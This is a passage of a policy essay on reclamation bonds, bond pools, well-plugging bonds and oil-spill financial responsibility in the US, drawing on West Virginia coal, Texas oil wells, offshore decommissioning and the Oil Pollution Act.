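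These self-bonds did not cause the large loss that people feared. By October 2017 all three companies had completed their reorganisation plans and had replaced their self-bonds or were expected to. Similarly, six listed coal companies that together held 52% of West Virginia's permits went bankrupt between April 2014 and January 2016, and none had forfeited a bond there by 2018.

In *Financial Assurance*, Malone and Winslow cite the three bankruptcies as evidence that self-bonding no longer works. It did fail as assurance, because the companies' promises were worth least when Wyoming needed them. The public escaped the cost, probably because the companies were worth more to their creditors as working businesses than in liquidation, and the companies needed valid assurance to keep mining. These incentives would not protect a state whose mines had no future.

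In August 2016 OSMRE advised states to stop accepting new self-bonds, but it later withdrew the advice. In 2018 GAO recommended that Congress consider abolishing self-bonds. A landowners' group quoted in Climate Home News' *US agency calls for ban on controversial coal mine 'self-bonds'* thought it was the right time to act, because the remaining self-bonded companies had good credit and surety bonds seemed fairly cheap. Savage (2022) testified to Congress that many states had since ended the practice, although some old self-bonds remained.

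### Why a pool fails when companies fail together

The reorganised companies did not keep all their mines. Lexington Coal Company bought many of Alpha's idle ones. Patriot Coal, another bankrupt producer, sold most of its assets to Blackhawk Mining and to another coal producer, ERP Environmental Fund. Both buyers operated in West Virginia, where companies do not post full-cost bonds.

West Virginia has set bonds at $1,000 to $5,000 an acre since 2001. When a company defaults, the state's special reclamation funds pay any reclamation costs that its bond doesn't cover. These funds form the state's bond pool, and most of their money comes from a tax of 27.9 cents on each ton of coal. The table shows how much they have had to cover on forfeited permits up to August 2019, based on figures from the West Virginia Legislative Auditor's *Special Reclamation Funds Report* (2021).

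| Type of permit | Reclamation cost | Bonds posted | Bonds collected | Coverage ratio (posted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underground mines | $93.7 million | $4.4 million | $3.5 million | 0.05 |
| Surface mines | $202.6 million | $23.4 million | $17.1 million | 0.12 |
| Other, such as processing plants | $62.4 million | $8.0 million | $6.5 million | 0.13 |
| All | $358.7 million | $35.9 million | $27.2 million | 0.10 |

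A ratio of 0.10 is not itself a failure, because the pool exists to pay the other 90%, but it gives a company little reason to finish reclamation. If reclamation will cost $1 million and the bond is $100,000, an owner who abandons the site saves $900,000. Federal law bars companies linked to certain violations and forfeitures from getting new permits, which should deter owners who plan to keep mining but will hardly deter one who is leaving the industry.

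A bond pool works like insurance and depends on defaults occurring at a fairly steady rate. Suppose a pool covers 100 mines, each with a 2% chance of defaulting in any year, and each default costs the pool $10 million. On average, two mines will default each year. If the pool holds $60 million, it can pay for six defaults. When defaults are independent, seven or more will occur in only about 0.4% of years.

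Now suppose the average chance of default is still 2%, but the coal market slumps in one year out of ten. The chance is 11% in a slump and 1% otherwise. Seven or more mines will then default in about 9% of years, so the pool runs out of money more than 20 times as often, even though its average losses are the same.

In practice a slump also cuts the pool's income, because the tax depends on tonnage. West Virginia had 301 operating mines in 2008 and 123 in 2016. A mine that has stopped producing pays no tax at all, although it still needs reclamation. (The American nuclear industry also shares the cost of an accident among its members, but collects most of the money afterwards.)

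### ERP Environmental Fund

The failure of one large member can endanger a bond pool as much as an industry slump can. In March 2020 ERP laid off all its workers and stopped work at its mines. The company held 111 permits in West Virginia, backed by about $125 million in surety bonds, and had accumulated 160 environmental violations.

The state would normally have revoked the permits and collected on the bonds. But one surety, Indemnity National Insurance Company, had issued almost all of them, and the state told a court that collecting risked "potentially bankrupting the Defendant's principal surety" and overwhelming the reclamation fund. It asked the court to appoint a receiver to run ERP's affairs instead. Indemnity agreed to lend or contribute $1 million for the first 90 days, according to Mining Connection.

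The state estimated that cleaning up ERP's mines would cost more than $230 million, of which the bonds covered at most 54%. If Indemnity had paid in full, the state's special reclamation funds would have needed to find at least $105 million. If Indemnity had paid nothing, they would have needed to find the full amount, and a year later they held only about $190 million. The funds could perhaps have stayed solvent if ERP alone had failed, but not if its surety had failed too. Even if Indemnity had paid in full, they would have had little left for other mines, which an actuary had projected would cost them nearly $500 million over 20 years.

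The Legislative Auditor suggested that ERP's remaining mines could cost $830 million to reclaim. The auditor assumed that the mines' bonds, by then reduced to $83 million, would cover 10% of the cost, as bonds had in past forfeitures. Those forfeitures involved other companies' mines, so the state's lower estimate is probably more reliable.

The receivership provided more time. By the end of 2020, ERP had sold some permits and forfeited others, leaving 91. In August 2021, the Interior Department told West Virginia that its coal mine cleanup programme violated federal law (Greenwire, *U.S. Interior Dept. orders W.Va. to bolster coal mine cleanup program*, 2021).

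### Two-thirds of the bonds with one surety

As of March 2021, Indemnity had issued 66.9% of West Virginia's coal reclamation bonds by value, about $620 million. Five sureties had issued 90.7%. State law set no limit on how much any one surety could guarantee.

The US Treasury limits any single federal bond to 10% of the surety's capital and surplus, unless the surety shares the risk. Indemnity's limit was about $7.3 million, which implies capital and surplus of about $73 million. Its bonds for ERP alone came to 1.7 times its capital and surplus, and all its coal bonds in the state came to 8.5 times. Reinsurance and collateral from the mining companies may have reduced Indemnity's exposure, but the state evidently did not think they would be enough.

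Indemnity's clients were also likely to fail together. Of the 27 companies for which it had guaranteed $4 million or more, 23 had been through bankruptcy or shown another sign of financial trouble. Yet its bonds in the state grew from about $450 million to $620 million in the year after the ERP lawsuit, with the regulator's approval.

This is a problem for Boyd's argument that sureties will police their clients. Early and colleagues say an experienced surety should check a mine's remaining life, its sales contracts and whether reclamation is keeping pace with mining, and should treat idle mines as a warning. Some sureties probably did this and turned the weaker companies away, which would leave those companies to whichever surety still accepted them. Careful monitoring by most sureties can therefore concentrate risk in the others.

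The same problem limits the benefit of replacing self-bonds. West Virginia held $140 million of them in 2017 but apparently none by 2021, when surety bonds made up about 97% of its assurance and collateral the other 3%. A surety bond is much more reliable than a self-bond, but only if the surety can pay when several clients default at once.

### What the remaining mines would cost

OSMRE has no reliable estimate of the cost of reclaiming every mine opened since 1977. The most commonly cited figure comes from *Repairing the Damage* (2021), in which the environmental group Appalachian Voices estimated that reclamation in seven eastern states would cost $7.5 billion to $9.8 billion. The $3.8 billion in available bonds would cover 39% to 51% of that.

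The group used state and federal records to estimate how much land still needed work. It counted 207,000 acres with no significant reclamation and 426,000 acres with some, in Alabama, Kentucky, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Tennessee, Virginia and West Virginia. It then applied average costs per acre for surface mines, the surface works of underground mines, and processing plants, and included long-term water treatment. The resulting estimate averages roughly $12,000 to $15,500 an acre.

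Average costs do not reflect the differences between sites, and water treatment is especially hard to predict. Solvent companies will do some of the work themselves, so the gap of $3.7 billion to $6 billion is not a forecast of what the public will pay. But regulators cannot freely move money between mines, so a surplus on one permit does not help with a shortfall on another. A single total can therefore make the bonds look more useful than they are.

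Bonds covered less than half of the cleanup cost in Kentucky and West Virginia but up to two-thirds in Pennsylvania, according to the Associated Press' *Appalachian States Face Billions In Mining Cleanup* (2021). West Virginia University's *West Virginia's Mine Land Reclamation System* (2024) compares $1.1 billion in bonds and reclamation funds with a cost of $2.3 billion to $3.6 billion. This range is almost the same as the one the Appalachian Voices figures imply for the state, so it probably isn't independent confirmation.

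### The rules and the fund in 2025 and 2026

West Virginia's pool has not collapsed. The state added only four forfeited permits to its inventory in the year to June 2024, according to OSMRE's *Annual Evaluation Report* (2024). But it finished reclaiming the land at only three forfeited sites, and it still had 280 forfeited permits.

The state's main land reclamation fund held $16.0 million in September 2025 (West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection, 2026), less than half its balance in March 2021. The separate trust fund for water treatment had grown from $152 million to $208 million. The coal tax raises about $24.5 million, according to a presentation on mine drainage (Bostic, 2026). If that is a normal year's revenue, another failure the size of ERP's would cost more than four years of tax revenue even if the surety paid in full, and more than nine years if it paid nothing.

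Since August 2025, federal rules have included a West Virginia law that requires the state to keep a database of reclamation liabilities, including water treatment, at every mine permitted since 1977 and not yet fully released. The database should eventually let the pool plan with better data than averages. OSMRE declined to require the state to publish a yearly finding on whether its funds are sufficient, according to PRIA's *West Virginia Builds a Database for Coal Mine Cleanup*.

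Idle mines remain a weak point. In December 2020 the Legislative Auditor found 61 permits that had been inactive for longer than the usual limits, some for more than 20 years. State rules generally required a bond for the full cost of reclamation before a permit could stay inactive that long, but only five of the 61 had one. In December 2025 OSMRE (2025) partly approved changes to the state's rules on inactive mines and on bonds at permit renewal. Bostic lists a ten-year inactive status among the recent approvals. A longer idle period gives the coal market time to recover, but the company may fail before it reclaims the site.

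Ohio has begun to move away from relying on a bond pool alone. In 2026 OSMRE partly approved a revised version of the pool, along with an option for companies to post full-cost bonds, according to PRIA's *Feds Approve West Virginia's Coal Mining Rule Tweaks*. The option should reduce what the pool has to cover, but it could also weaken the pool if financially strong companies leave for cheap surety bonds and only the companies most likely to default remain.

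## Oil and gas wells: low bonds, orphaned wells and a test of whether bonding changes behaviour

When an oil or gas well stops making money, its operator must plug it. A crew pulls out the equipment, pumps cement into the bore to seal off the layers of oil, gas and groundwater, and restores the surface. An unplugged well can leak gas into the air and brine into drinking water. On federal land, the law requires the operator to post a bond for this work before disturbing the ground. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) managed about 91,000 wells capable of production in late 2024, according to its proposed rule *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026). States set their own bonds for wells on state and private land.

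An orphaned well is an unplugged well with no solvent owner for a regulator to hold responsible. Many wells become orphaned by passing through a series of owners, each financially weaker than the last. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026) summarises a working paper on wells in California, Texas, Colorado and Pennsylvania. The economist Catherine Hausman and her co-authors found that large companies transfer their low-value wells to companies with fewer wells and lower profits, and that these transfers are associated with greater environmental risk.

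Low bonds make such sales profitable. Suppose a well will earn $30,000 over its last few years and then cost $75,000 to plug. An owner that can and expects to pay for the plugging will lose $45,000 by keeping the well. A company with no other assets and a $10,000 bond can collect the $30,000, forfeit the bond and end up $20,000 ahead. The first owner could pay this company up to $45,000 to take the well and be no worse off. Together the two companies gain $65,000 from the sale, which is the part of the plugging bill that falls on the public. If the bond were $75,000, the buyer would also lose $45,000 on the well, and the companies would gain nothing from the sale.

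Some of these sales probably make sense anyway. A small firm with low overheads may be able to run a marginal well at a profit when a large firm cannot, and the working paper allows for cost savings of this kind. But the price of the well looks much the same whether or not the sale makes sense.

Bankruptcy law favours regulators more for oil and gas wells than Boyd's general account of environmental claims would suggest. *Cleaned out*, by the energy finance think tank IEEFA, explains that bankruptcy does not erase the duty to plug wells, and that cleanup ranks high among the claims on a bankrupt company. But Greg Rogers, who has co-written two reports on the subject, warned in DeSmog's *With Bankruptcies Mounting* that regulators may be "first in line when there is nothing there."

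### One bond for many wells

Regulators often accept a blanket bond, a single bond that covers many wells. Until 2024, the minimum bond for federal leases was $10,000 for one lease, $25,000 for all of a company's leases in a state, or $150,000 for all its leases in the country. The Bureau of Land Management could ask for more.

BLM reported in 2024 that the average nationwide bond covered 295 wells and came to $671 a well, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. WORC's *Rural Westerners Condemn BLM's Rollback of 2024 Bonding Rates*, a statement from a network of campaign groups, cites BLM research that put the cost of plugging at $35,000 to $200,000 a well. If the operator of 295 wells had failed with all of them unplugged, the government would have held about $198,000 to cover plugging costs of $10 million to $59 million, a coverage ratio of between 0.003 and 0.02.

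State rules could be just as lenient. Colorado used to accept $60,000 for up to 100 wells and $100,000 for any larger number, so a company with 101 wells could buy another 900 without increasing its bond. This was a problem because weak companies in the industry grow by acquiring other companies' old wells.

The table applies the federal minimums to two imaginary operators, one with two wells on a single lease and one with 50 wells across a state.

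| Minimum bond | Wells | Bond per well | Coverage ratio if the operator fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease bond before 2024, $10,000 | 2 | $5,000 | 0.03 to 0.14 |
| Lease bond under the 2024 rule, $150,000 | 2 | $75,000 | 0.38 to 2.1 |
| Statewide bond before 2024, $25,000 | 50 | $500 | 0.003 to 0.01 |
| Statewide bond under the 2024 rule, $500,000 | 50 | $10,000 | 0.05 to 0.29 |

These are worst cases, because a solvent operator plugs its own wells and a failing one can often sell its good wells. Even so, the 2024 rule left the larger operator's bond far below the cost of plugging its wells. The rule came closest to covering the full cost for operators with only a few wells.

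### The federal minimum since 1960

The $10,000 minimum bond for a lease dated from 1960. Bob LeResche, a former head of Alaska's natural resources department who sits on the board of one of the campaign groups, told WORC that a 1960 dollar is worth $10.95 today. On that basis, the minimum would have had to rise to about $110,000 to keep up with inflation. The $150,000 that BLM adopted in April 2024 was fifteen times the old minimum, but only about a third higher after inflation. The same rule raised the statewide minimum to $500,000 and abolished nationwide bonds.

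BLM gave operators until June 2025 to replace nationwide bonds, until June 2026 to raise statewide bonds and until June 2027 to raise lease bonds. The *Extension of phase-in deadline for federal onshore oil and gas statewide bonds* later moved the statewide deadline to June 2027 too.

On 24 June 2026 the agency proposed to go back to $10,000 and $25,000, and asked whether it should bring back nationwide bonds. The change was still a proposal in late August, when Groetzinger (2026) reported in *Commenters overwhelmingly oppose BLM's rollback of oil and gas rule, analysis finds* that 99.5% of 15,822 public comments opposed it. Groetzinger writes for a campaign group that opposes the change, and comment counts mostly reflect who has organised a campaign. If BLM adopts the proposal before June 2027, many operators will never have had to raise their old bonds.

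BLM concedes that lower minimums could weaken the incentive to reclaim well sites, but says its staff review each bond at least every five years and can raise it where the risk is high. Under a recent policy, they also demand full cover from any operator with more than half its wells idle. That policy is sensible, because operators can put off plugging a well at little cost by leaving it idle.

The record of such reviews is not encouraging, however. BLM could raise individual bonds long before 2024, but the average nationwide bond was still only about $198,000, a third above the minimum, for 295 wells. Government auditors repeatedly warned that the old minimums gave companies too little reason to clean up. The newer policy may work better, but it relies on staff finding the risky operators before they run out of money.

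### The Texas requirement of 2001

Texas provides the best evidence on whether bonds change what operators do. In June 2001 the state legislature passed a law requiring all oil and gas operators to post bonds, extending a partial requirement from 1991. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses the law's gradual phase-in to separate its effects from those of other changes in the industry.

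Texas operators must renew a licence every year, in a month assigned by the Railroad Commission, the state's oil and gas regulator. From March 2002, operators needed a bond to renew. A company with a March renewal needed a bond immediately, while a company with a February renewal could operate without one until February 2003. Companies could not choose their month, and Boomhower's online appendix shows that those with different months had similar output and numbers of leases, so the timing was close to random.

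Boomhower measured exit by comparing operators whose licences came up for renewal shortly before March 2002 with those whose licences came up shortly after. To measure production, Boomhower compared companies that already had to hold a bond with companies that did not yet, in the same month, so both groups faced the same oil price.

The share of operators leaving the industry at renewal rose from about 10% to about 16%. Nearly all of the increase came from small firms. The table shows the appendix's estimates for the smallest four-fifths of firms and the largest fifth.

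| Outcome | Smallest 80% of firms | Largest 20% of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | Up 10 and 11 percentage points in the two smallest fifths, 5 in the third and 4 in the fourth | Up 1 point, within the range of chance |
| Oil and gas output | Down about 5% once bonded | Took over most of the production that small firms gave up |
| Orphaned wells per lease, among firms leaving the industry | Down from 0.089 to 0.029 | Down from 0.017 to 0.010, within the range of chance |
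| Violations of water-protection rules | Down about 33% | No meaningful change |

Three-fifths of Texas operators had annual revenue below about $251,000 in 2010 dollars, and the smallest fifth had less than $27,000. For an operator in that smallest fifth, plugging one well at the low end of BLM's cost range could take most of a year's revenue or more.

Many small firms sold their wells as the deadline approached. In the year of the rollout, 15.6% of the leases held by the smallest three-fifths of firms changed hands, compared with 9.0% in the surrounding years. The rate for their better leases rose from 3.9% to 12.8%. The sales bunched in the month of renewal and the two months before it, which suggests that the bond prompted them. The largest firms' leases changed hands about as often as usual.

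Most of the production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, and Boomhower thinks it may have been doing more harm than good. These wells resemble Shavell's example of a plant that nobody should run.

The requirement had a large effect on orphaned wells. Companies leaving the industry orphaned a total of about 16 wells a month before it and about three afterwards. The share of departing Texas operators that left orphaned wells fell by 4.7 percentage points, and by 4.6 points relative to Louisiana, which had no such change in the law. A national shock, such as a rise in the oil price, would presumably have affected both states. Boomhower also reviewed the other rules that Texas introduced in 2001 and 2002 and found them mostly procedural.

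The evidence on safety is weaker. Boomhower measured changes in violations and blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) from June 2001, when the law passed, nine months before any operator needed the new bond. Those results therefore rely on a before-and-after comparison and do not use the staggered renewals. Violations per lease fell by about 23% across all firms, an estimate that is only just statistically significant. Blowouts fell by 69%, or by 51% relative to Louisiana, but Boomhower could not reliably match them to individual operators and so could not compare small firms with large ones.

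Operators may well have started to behave better before the bonds took effect, because they knew a surety would soon examine their records. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the study, explains that premiums depended on an operator's safety history as well as its ability to pay. This is more encouraging than the flat rates in Boyd's 1994 schedule. The summary also attributes part of the fall in violations to the departure of the companies with the worst records, rather than to companies becoming more careful. The result for the public is similar, but a scheme that works by driving out bad operators needs good ones to replace them.

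Boomhower counted orphaned wells, not the cost of plugging them, so the study cannot show whether the bonds were large enough. Even a bond worth a small fraction of the cost might produce these results if a bad operator's main obstacle is finding a surety willing to cover it. The study compares having a bond with not having one, so it gives little idea of what a larger bond would add.

The change in bonding rules may also have only delayed the orphaning of some wells. When a small firm sold a well to a larger one in 2002, the small firm could no longer abandon it, but somebody still had to plug it eventually. The main estimates cover roughly three years on either side of the change, and a well can be sold several times after that. A useful check would be to count how many of the wells sold in 2002 are orphans today.

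### Offshore: holding former owners to the bill

Plugging a well at sea costs far more than on land, and the operator also has to remove platforms and deal with pipelines. The whole job is called decommissioning. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management's *Risk Management and Financial Assurance for OCS Lease and Grant Obligations* (2026) puts the total cost of decommissioning in US federal waters at $35 billion to $41 billion. In 2015 GAO found that the government held assurance for less than 8% of the $38.2 billion it then expected decommissioning to cost.

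Offshore, if the present owner cannot pay, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) and its sister agency can also turn to co-owners and then to previous owners, who remain liable for obligations that built up before they sold. An oil major that sells an old platform to a small company may therefore have to pay for those obligations years later.

This should make sellers careful about who buys their properties, but large companies still often sell ageing ones to smaller, less experienced companies, including private equity firms. More than 30 offshore companies have gone bankrupt since 2009. Bankruptcies have slowed since 2019, but the losses from them have risen because some of the properties have no previous owner to pursue.

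BOEM's 2024 rule tried to make current owners provide the money for decommissioning. A company would have to post additional assurance unless it had an investment-grade credit rating (BBB− or better) or oil and gas reserves worth at least three times the cost of decommissioning the facilities that produce them. Former owners' wealth would not exempt it. BOEM set the required amount to have a 70% chance of covering the full cost of decommissioning each facility, and expected the rule to require $6.9 billion in new assurance, phased in over three years.

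Oil industry groups and several states sued in June 2024, before the rule took effect. In April 2025 the new administration joined them in asking the court to pause the case while the government reconsidered the rule, and the court agreed. By March 2026 BOEM had not demanded any of the $6.9 billion and had proposed a replacement rule that would lower the burden on industry by about $6.2 billion.

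The proposal would exempt a company if either it or a former owner had a credit rating of BB− or better, three steps lower than before. Where BOEM still required assurance, the amount would have only a 50% chance of covering the cost. Both percentages fall short of Boyd's rule that the sum should be the top of the realistic range. The two resulting estimates of the total bill differ by only about 15%, so most of the $6.2 billion must come from the lower credit threshold and from counting former owners.

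The replacement was still a proposal in May 2026, when companies and other agencies submitted comments. In July the Interior Department merged BOEM with the offshore safety regulator. Stevenson (2026), in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, reports that critics complain the merger reverses a reform made after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The 2024 rule has not been applied in practice, so nobody yet knows whether sureties would have supplied $6.9 billion of cover for the weaker companies in the Gulf.

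Industry groups argue that they should not have to. IPAA's *Coalition Offshore Financial Assurance Comment Letter May 15 2026* (2026), from a group of trade associations, claims that earlier law already protected taxpayers from almost all the liability, and that BOEM ignored this. The argument has considerable merit. If Chevron or Shell once owned a platform and can pay to remove it, a bond from the present owner mainly protects Chevron or Shell. They can protect themselves by asking the buyer for a bond when they sell.

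The argument is weaker for properties whose former owners are gone, and BOEM says losses on those properties have been rising. It also covers only who pays. A small company has no more reason to save for removing its platform if it expects somebody else to do it than if it expects the public to.

### W&T Offshore and its sureties

A surety usually cannot cancel a bond, so if it begins to doubt the client, its main protection is to ask for collateral. It may claim a right to collateral under the indemnity agreement, in which the client promises to repay any loss. W&T Offshore, a Houston company that has produced oil and gas in the Gulf since 1983, faced a large claim of this kind.

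A group of W&T's sureties asked for $250 million in collateral on top of what the company had already agreed to provide, according to Pipeline & Gas Journal's *Texas Oil Company Challenges $250 Million Insurance Collateral Demand*. W&T sued, alleging that the sureties had colluded to raise its premiums and collateral. According to The Texas Lawbook, lawyers for some of the sureties replied that the sureties' right to collateral under the indemnity agreement was a question of law for the court.

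The $250 million demand was very large for a company of W&T's size. At the end of September 2025, W&T Offshore (2025) had $124.8 million in unrestricted cash and $350.4 million of debt, so the demand was about twice its unrestricted cash. W&T Offshore's *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) shows that business had improved, with rising oil prices and more than $52 million of free cash flow in six months. At that pace, generating $250 million would still take more than two years. The company says it normally spends $35 million to $45 million a year on decommissioning, so the demand equalled about six years of spending on the work the bonds guarantee.

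A demand like this can help cause the default that the surety fears. The client has to hand over cash or borrow it, which leaves less for maintaining its wells and plugging the old ones. Its lenders may then want better terms themselves. When a company has several sureties, each has a reason to ask early, as depositors do in a bank run, because collateral that goes to one is not available to the others. Sureties might therefore make similar demands at about the same time without colluding, and W&T will have to address that possibility to win its antitrust claim.

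In this case W&T did not have to pay. In June 2025 two of its largest sureties settled, dropped their demands for collateral and fixed its premiums at their historical rates until the end of 2026. That month a magistrate judge recommended refusing two other insurers an early court order for more than $100 million. A federal judge adopted the recommendation in March 2026, according to Law360's *W&T Offshore, Inc. et al v. Endurance Assurance Corporation et al*, which reports that the magistrate considered the insurers' allegations "speculation". The wider litigation continues. W&T told investors in August that it might have claims worth hundreds of millions of dollars, tripled if it wins on antitrust, but this is the company's own estimate.

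W&T's survival since then suggests that the sureties were too pessimistic, though it was helped by higher oil prices, which they could not have foreseen. They still had some reason to demand collateral when they did, because a surety that waits until a client is plainly failing will find nothing left to take as security. If courts will not enforce such demands until the danger is obvious, sureties will probably ask for collateral before they issue a bond, or decline to issue one. Small operators would then face the collateral problem at the start instead of partway through.

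### Whether tighter bonds destroy viable firms

Small operators on land and at sea make much the same complaint about bonds. A bond is cheap for a company with good credit, but a company without it may be unable to get one. At the 1.2% rate in Boyd's old schedule, a $150,000 lease bond would cost $1,800 a year. An operator that must post the full amount as collateral has to set aside $150,000 in cash, which most of the Texas companies in Boomhower's data would have struggled to do. BLM now accepts this argument, saying that high bonds tie up capital that could have gone into drilling.

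The SBA Office of Advocacy, the federal office that represents small businesses, says in *Advocacy Supports BOEM's Proposed Revisions to Offshore Financial Assurance Requirements* (2026) that BOEM's 2024 offshore rule would have harmed them unnecessarily. According to a law firm's analysis in the National Law Review (2026), smaller companies would have borne about $6 billion of the burden, and the rule favoured the largest and best-capitalised companies.

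The usual reply is that a company which can operate only because the public guarantees its plugging costs is not really viable. Evidence from Texas partly supports this. Many small firms left, but larger companies took over most of their production, and the better leases sold especially quickly. In the four years after the rollout, 5% to 6% of operators left each year, compared with 7% to 9% in the four years before. So some of the firms that left in 2002 would probably have left soon anyway, although rising oil prices may also explain the lower rate.

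I would not go as far as saying that every firm a bond drives out deserved to go.

 

Sureties judge credit as well as conduct, so a careful operator with little money can seem a worse risk to them than a careless one with plenty. They also tighten their terms for reasons unrelated to the operator, as they did with mining companies after 2001. The Texas figures don't show how many firms left because they were a bad risk and how many left only because they were small.

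Giving operators longer to pay would spare some of the careful ones. BOEM's 2024 rule relaxed the conditions on decommissioning accounts, which an operator can fill gradually while its wells are still earning. These accounts suit a company with good wells and little credit, but they do much less for the last buyer of an old well, because the well's remaining income may never cover the cost of plugging it. The regulator would then have to collect that money from an earlier owner.

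## Oil spills: certificates of financial responsibility under the Oil Pollution Act

When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, the Clean Water Act capped a shipowner's liability for an oil spill at $150 per ton. The ship measured about 95,000 gross tons (a measure of internal volume), so the cap was roughly $14 million. ExxonMobil puts the cleanup cost at $2.2 billion, according to GAO's *Maritime Transportation* (2007).

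Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which raised the liability caps and required operators of most large ships to prove in advance that they could pay claims up to the new caps. This proof covers liability for accidents, whereas most bonds for mines and wells cover end-of-life work.

### Who pays for a spill

Liability under the Act is strict. The Congressional Research Service's *Oil Spills* lists the only defences open to a ship's owner and operator as an act of God, an act of war, and the act or omission of certain third parties. They owe the cost of removing the oil, as well as damages for harm to property and wildlife, lost profits, lost tax revenue and extra public services.

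Older maritime rules generally allowed claims only against negligent shipowners, and only by victims whom the oil had physically touched. The Act dropped both conditions, so many more parties could claim. After the tanker Athos I spilled oil into the Delaware River in 2004, the operator of a nuclear power station that had suspended work for more than a week claimed $57 million in lost profits.

In return, the Act limits what the owner and operator must pay, depending on the ship's type and tonnage. The limit does not apply if the spill results from gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of federal safety, construction or operating rules, or if the responsible party fails to report the spill promptly.

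Ships over 300 gross tons, and some smaller ones, need a certificate of financial responsibility from the Coast Guard before they can operate in US waters. To get one, the owner or operator must show that it can pay up to its liability limit under the Act. It can use insurance, a surety bond or a guarantee, or it can self-insure by showing that it has enough assets of its own. The Coast Guard has admitted that a self-insured company can dissipate those assets without the agency knowing.

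The company that backs the certificate is called the guarantor, and claimants can sue it directly. It cannot refuse to pay because the shipowner missed a premium or broke a term of the policy. But the guarantor's liability never exceeds the sum it guaranteed, even when the shipowner loses its limit on liability. Removing that limit therefore gives victims no more money if the ship belongs to a company with no other assets, as many ships do.

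The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which gets most of its money from a tax on each barrel of oil, covers costs above the liability limit. If a ship has a $10 million limit and its spill costs $12 million, the fund pays the last $2 million. It also pays when the responsible party is unknown or insolvent. Claimants normally go to the responsible party first. If that party does not settle, they can turn to the fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oil Pollution Act of 1990 (OPA)* (2010).

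The barrel tax is the same for careful and careless companies, as are the fuel taxes that finance the state funds for leaking petrol tanks. Cargo ships and fishing boats can cause expensive spills from their own fuel tanks, but they contribute much less to the fund than the oil trade does.

### The sum for one large tanker

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Consumer Price Index Adjustments of Oil Pollution Act of 1990 Limits* (2022) raised the liability limits for vessels to reflect inflation since 2019. For a double-hulled tanker of more than 3,000 gross tons, the limit became $2,500 a gross ton or $21.5 million, whichever is greater. The table applies the successive rates to a tanker the size of the Exxon Valdez. The last column divides each limit by the $2.2 billion cost of the cleanup, without adjusting for inflation.

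| Rule | Rate per ton | Limit for 95,000 tons | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Water Act, before 1990 | $150 | $14.3 million | 0.006 |
| Oil Pollution Act, 1990 | $1,200 | $114 million | 0.05 |
| 2006 amendment, double hull | $1,900 | $180.5 million | 0.08 |
| 2022 adjustment, double hull | $2,500 | $237.5 million | 0.11 |

The certificate must also cover liability for hazardous substances under the Superfund law, at $300 a ton for a ship this large. That adds $28.5 million and brings the required sum to $266 million.

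Most of the improvement came in 1990, when the rate per ton rose eightfold. Consumer prices have more than doubled since then, so the present rate is worth about as much as the original $1,200 was in 1990. Repeating the Exxon Valdez cleanup would also cost more than twice as much today, so the true ratio is still about 0.05.

A tonnage formula is easy to apply, and nobody can manipulate it by submitting a low estimate, but tonnage is a poor guide to what a spill will cost. The officials and industry experts GAO interviewed thought the location, the season and the type of oil mattered more than the amount spilled. Heavy oil, for instance, barely evaporates, and crews may have to pick it off a beach by hand. A tanker that spilled 38,000 gallons of heavy fuel oil in the Gulf of Mexico in 1995 caused an estimated $7 million in removal costs, or $184 a gallon. The Athos I spilled about 260,000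 gallons, and by 2007 its removal costs and damage claims had passed $120 million, or about $460 a gallon.

### The insurers who would not sign

Most large ocean-going ships get their liability insurance from protection and indemnity clubs, mutual insurers owned by the shipowners they cover. The clubs had provided the guarantees required under earlier pollution law, but when the Coast Guard issued its rules for the new certificates in 1994, they refused to provide guarantees under the Oil Pollution Act.

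They had understandable reasons. A club normally reimburses a member after the member has paid a claim, and it can refuse if the member has broken the club's rules. A guarantor under the Act would have to pay claimants directly and would lose many of those defences. Because the clubs are mutuals, the other members would bear the cost. Shipowners also worried that courts would set the liability limits aside. An American insurers' representative told Congress that the "lack of standards" for valuing damage to nature might make guarantees impossible to write.

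Opponents of the rule forecast that insurance would cost seven to nine times as much, if shipowners could buy it at all. Some predicted the collapse of the world market for ship insurance or a complete halt to maritime trade. The highest official estimate of the cost of compliance was $450 million a year.

None of this happened. New specialist companies offered guarantees, and tankers kept arriving after the first deadline in December 1994. Premiums in 1996 totalled $70 million, less than a sixth of the worst estimate. The traditional insurers later told the Coast Guard that they had no firm information to support their testimony that the new cover would cost far more than the old. A Coast Guard official testified in 1999 that no guarantor had yet failed to meet the programme's expectations.

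Boyd takes the episode as evidence that private markets will supply assurance when the law requires it, and that industry predictions of disaster are mostly lobbying. The record supports much of this, but the new guarantors had an easier job than Boyd's account suggests. The clubs refused to sign the guarantees but kept insuring the ships against pollution, so a guarantor would usually have to pay only if the club did not. That risk is much smaller than the risk of insuring every spill from the first dollar, which probably explains much of the low price.

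Shipping can suffer badly when the underlying insurance disappears. In 2012, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude. Most major oil ports refuse tankers without such cover, and Iran's exports plummeted. Insurers withdrew war-risk cover for the Strait of Hormuz on 5 March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran. CSIS argues that this made the passage too risky financially even for owners who could find a crew, though missiles and mines presumably would have deterred many of them anyway. Even so, the 1994 forecast of a halt to trade looks less absurd than it did in 2001. It was wrong partly because the clubs kept providing the cover that mattered most.

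The new rules had some effect on who carried oil. The insurers' representative told Congress that three American barge companies had stopped carrying heavy "black" oil because of insurance costs and liability, and that larger operators had bought many small tugboat companies. When pressed, he could not name a firm that the Act had put out of business. There was a similar shift from small firms to large ones in Texas after the state required bonds for oil wells, though the evidence there is much stronger.

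Some states have required far more than the federal government. From 2000, California required oil-carrying ships to show that they could pay $1 billion, and Washington State required $500 million. Under the federal oil limit at that time, a tanker the size of the Exxon Valdez had to show only $114 million. The clubs' pollution cover, which runs to $1 billion a ship, made the higher sums feasible, so the federal limits were well below what insurers could supply for a large tanker.

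### Spills above the limit

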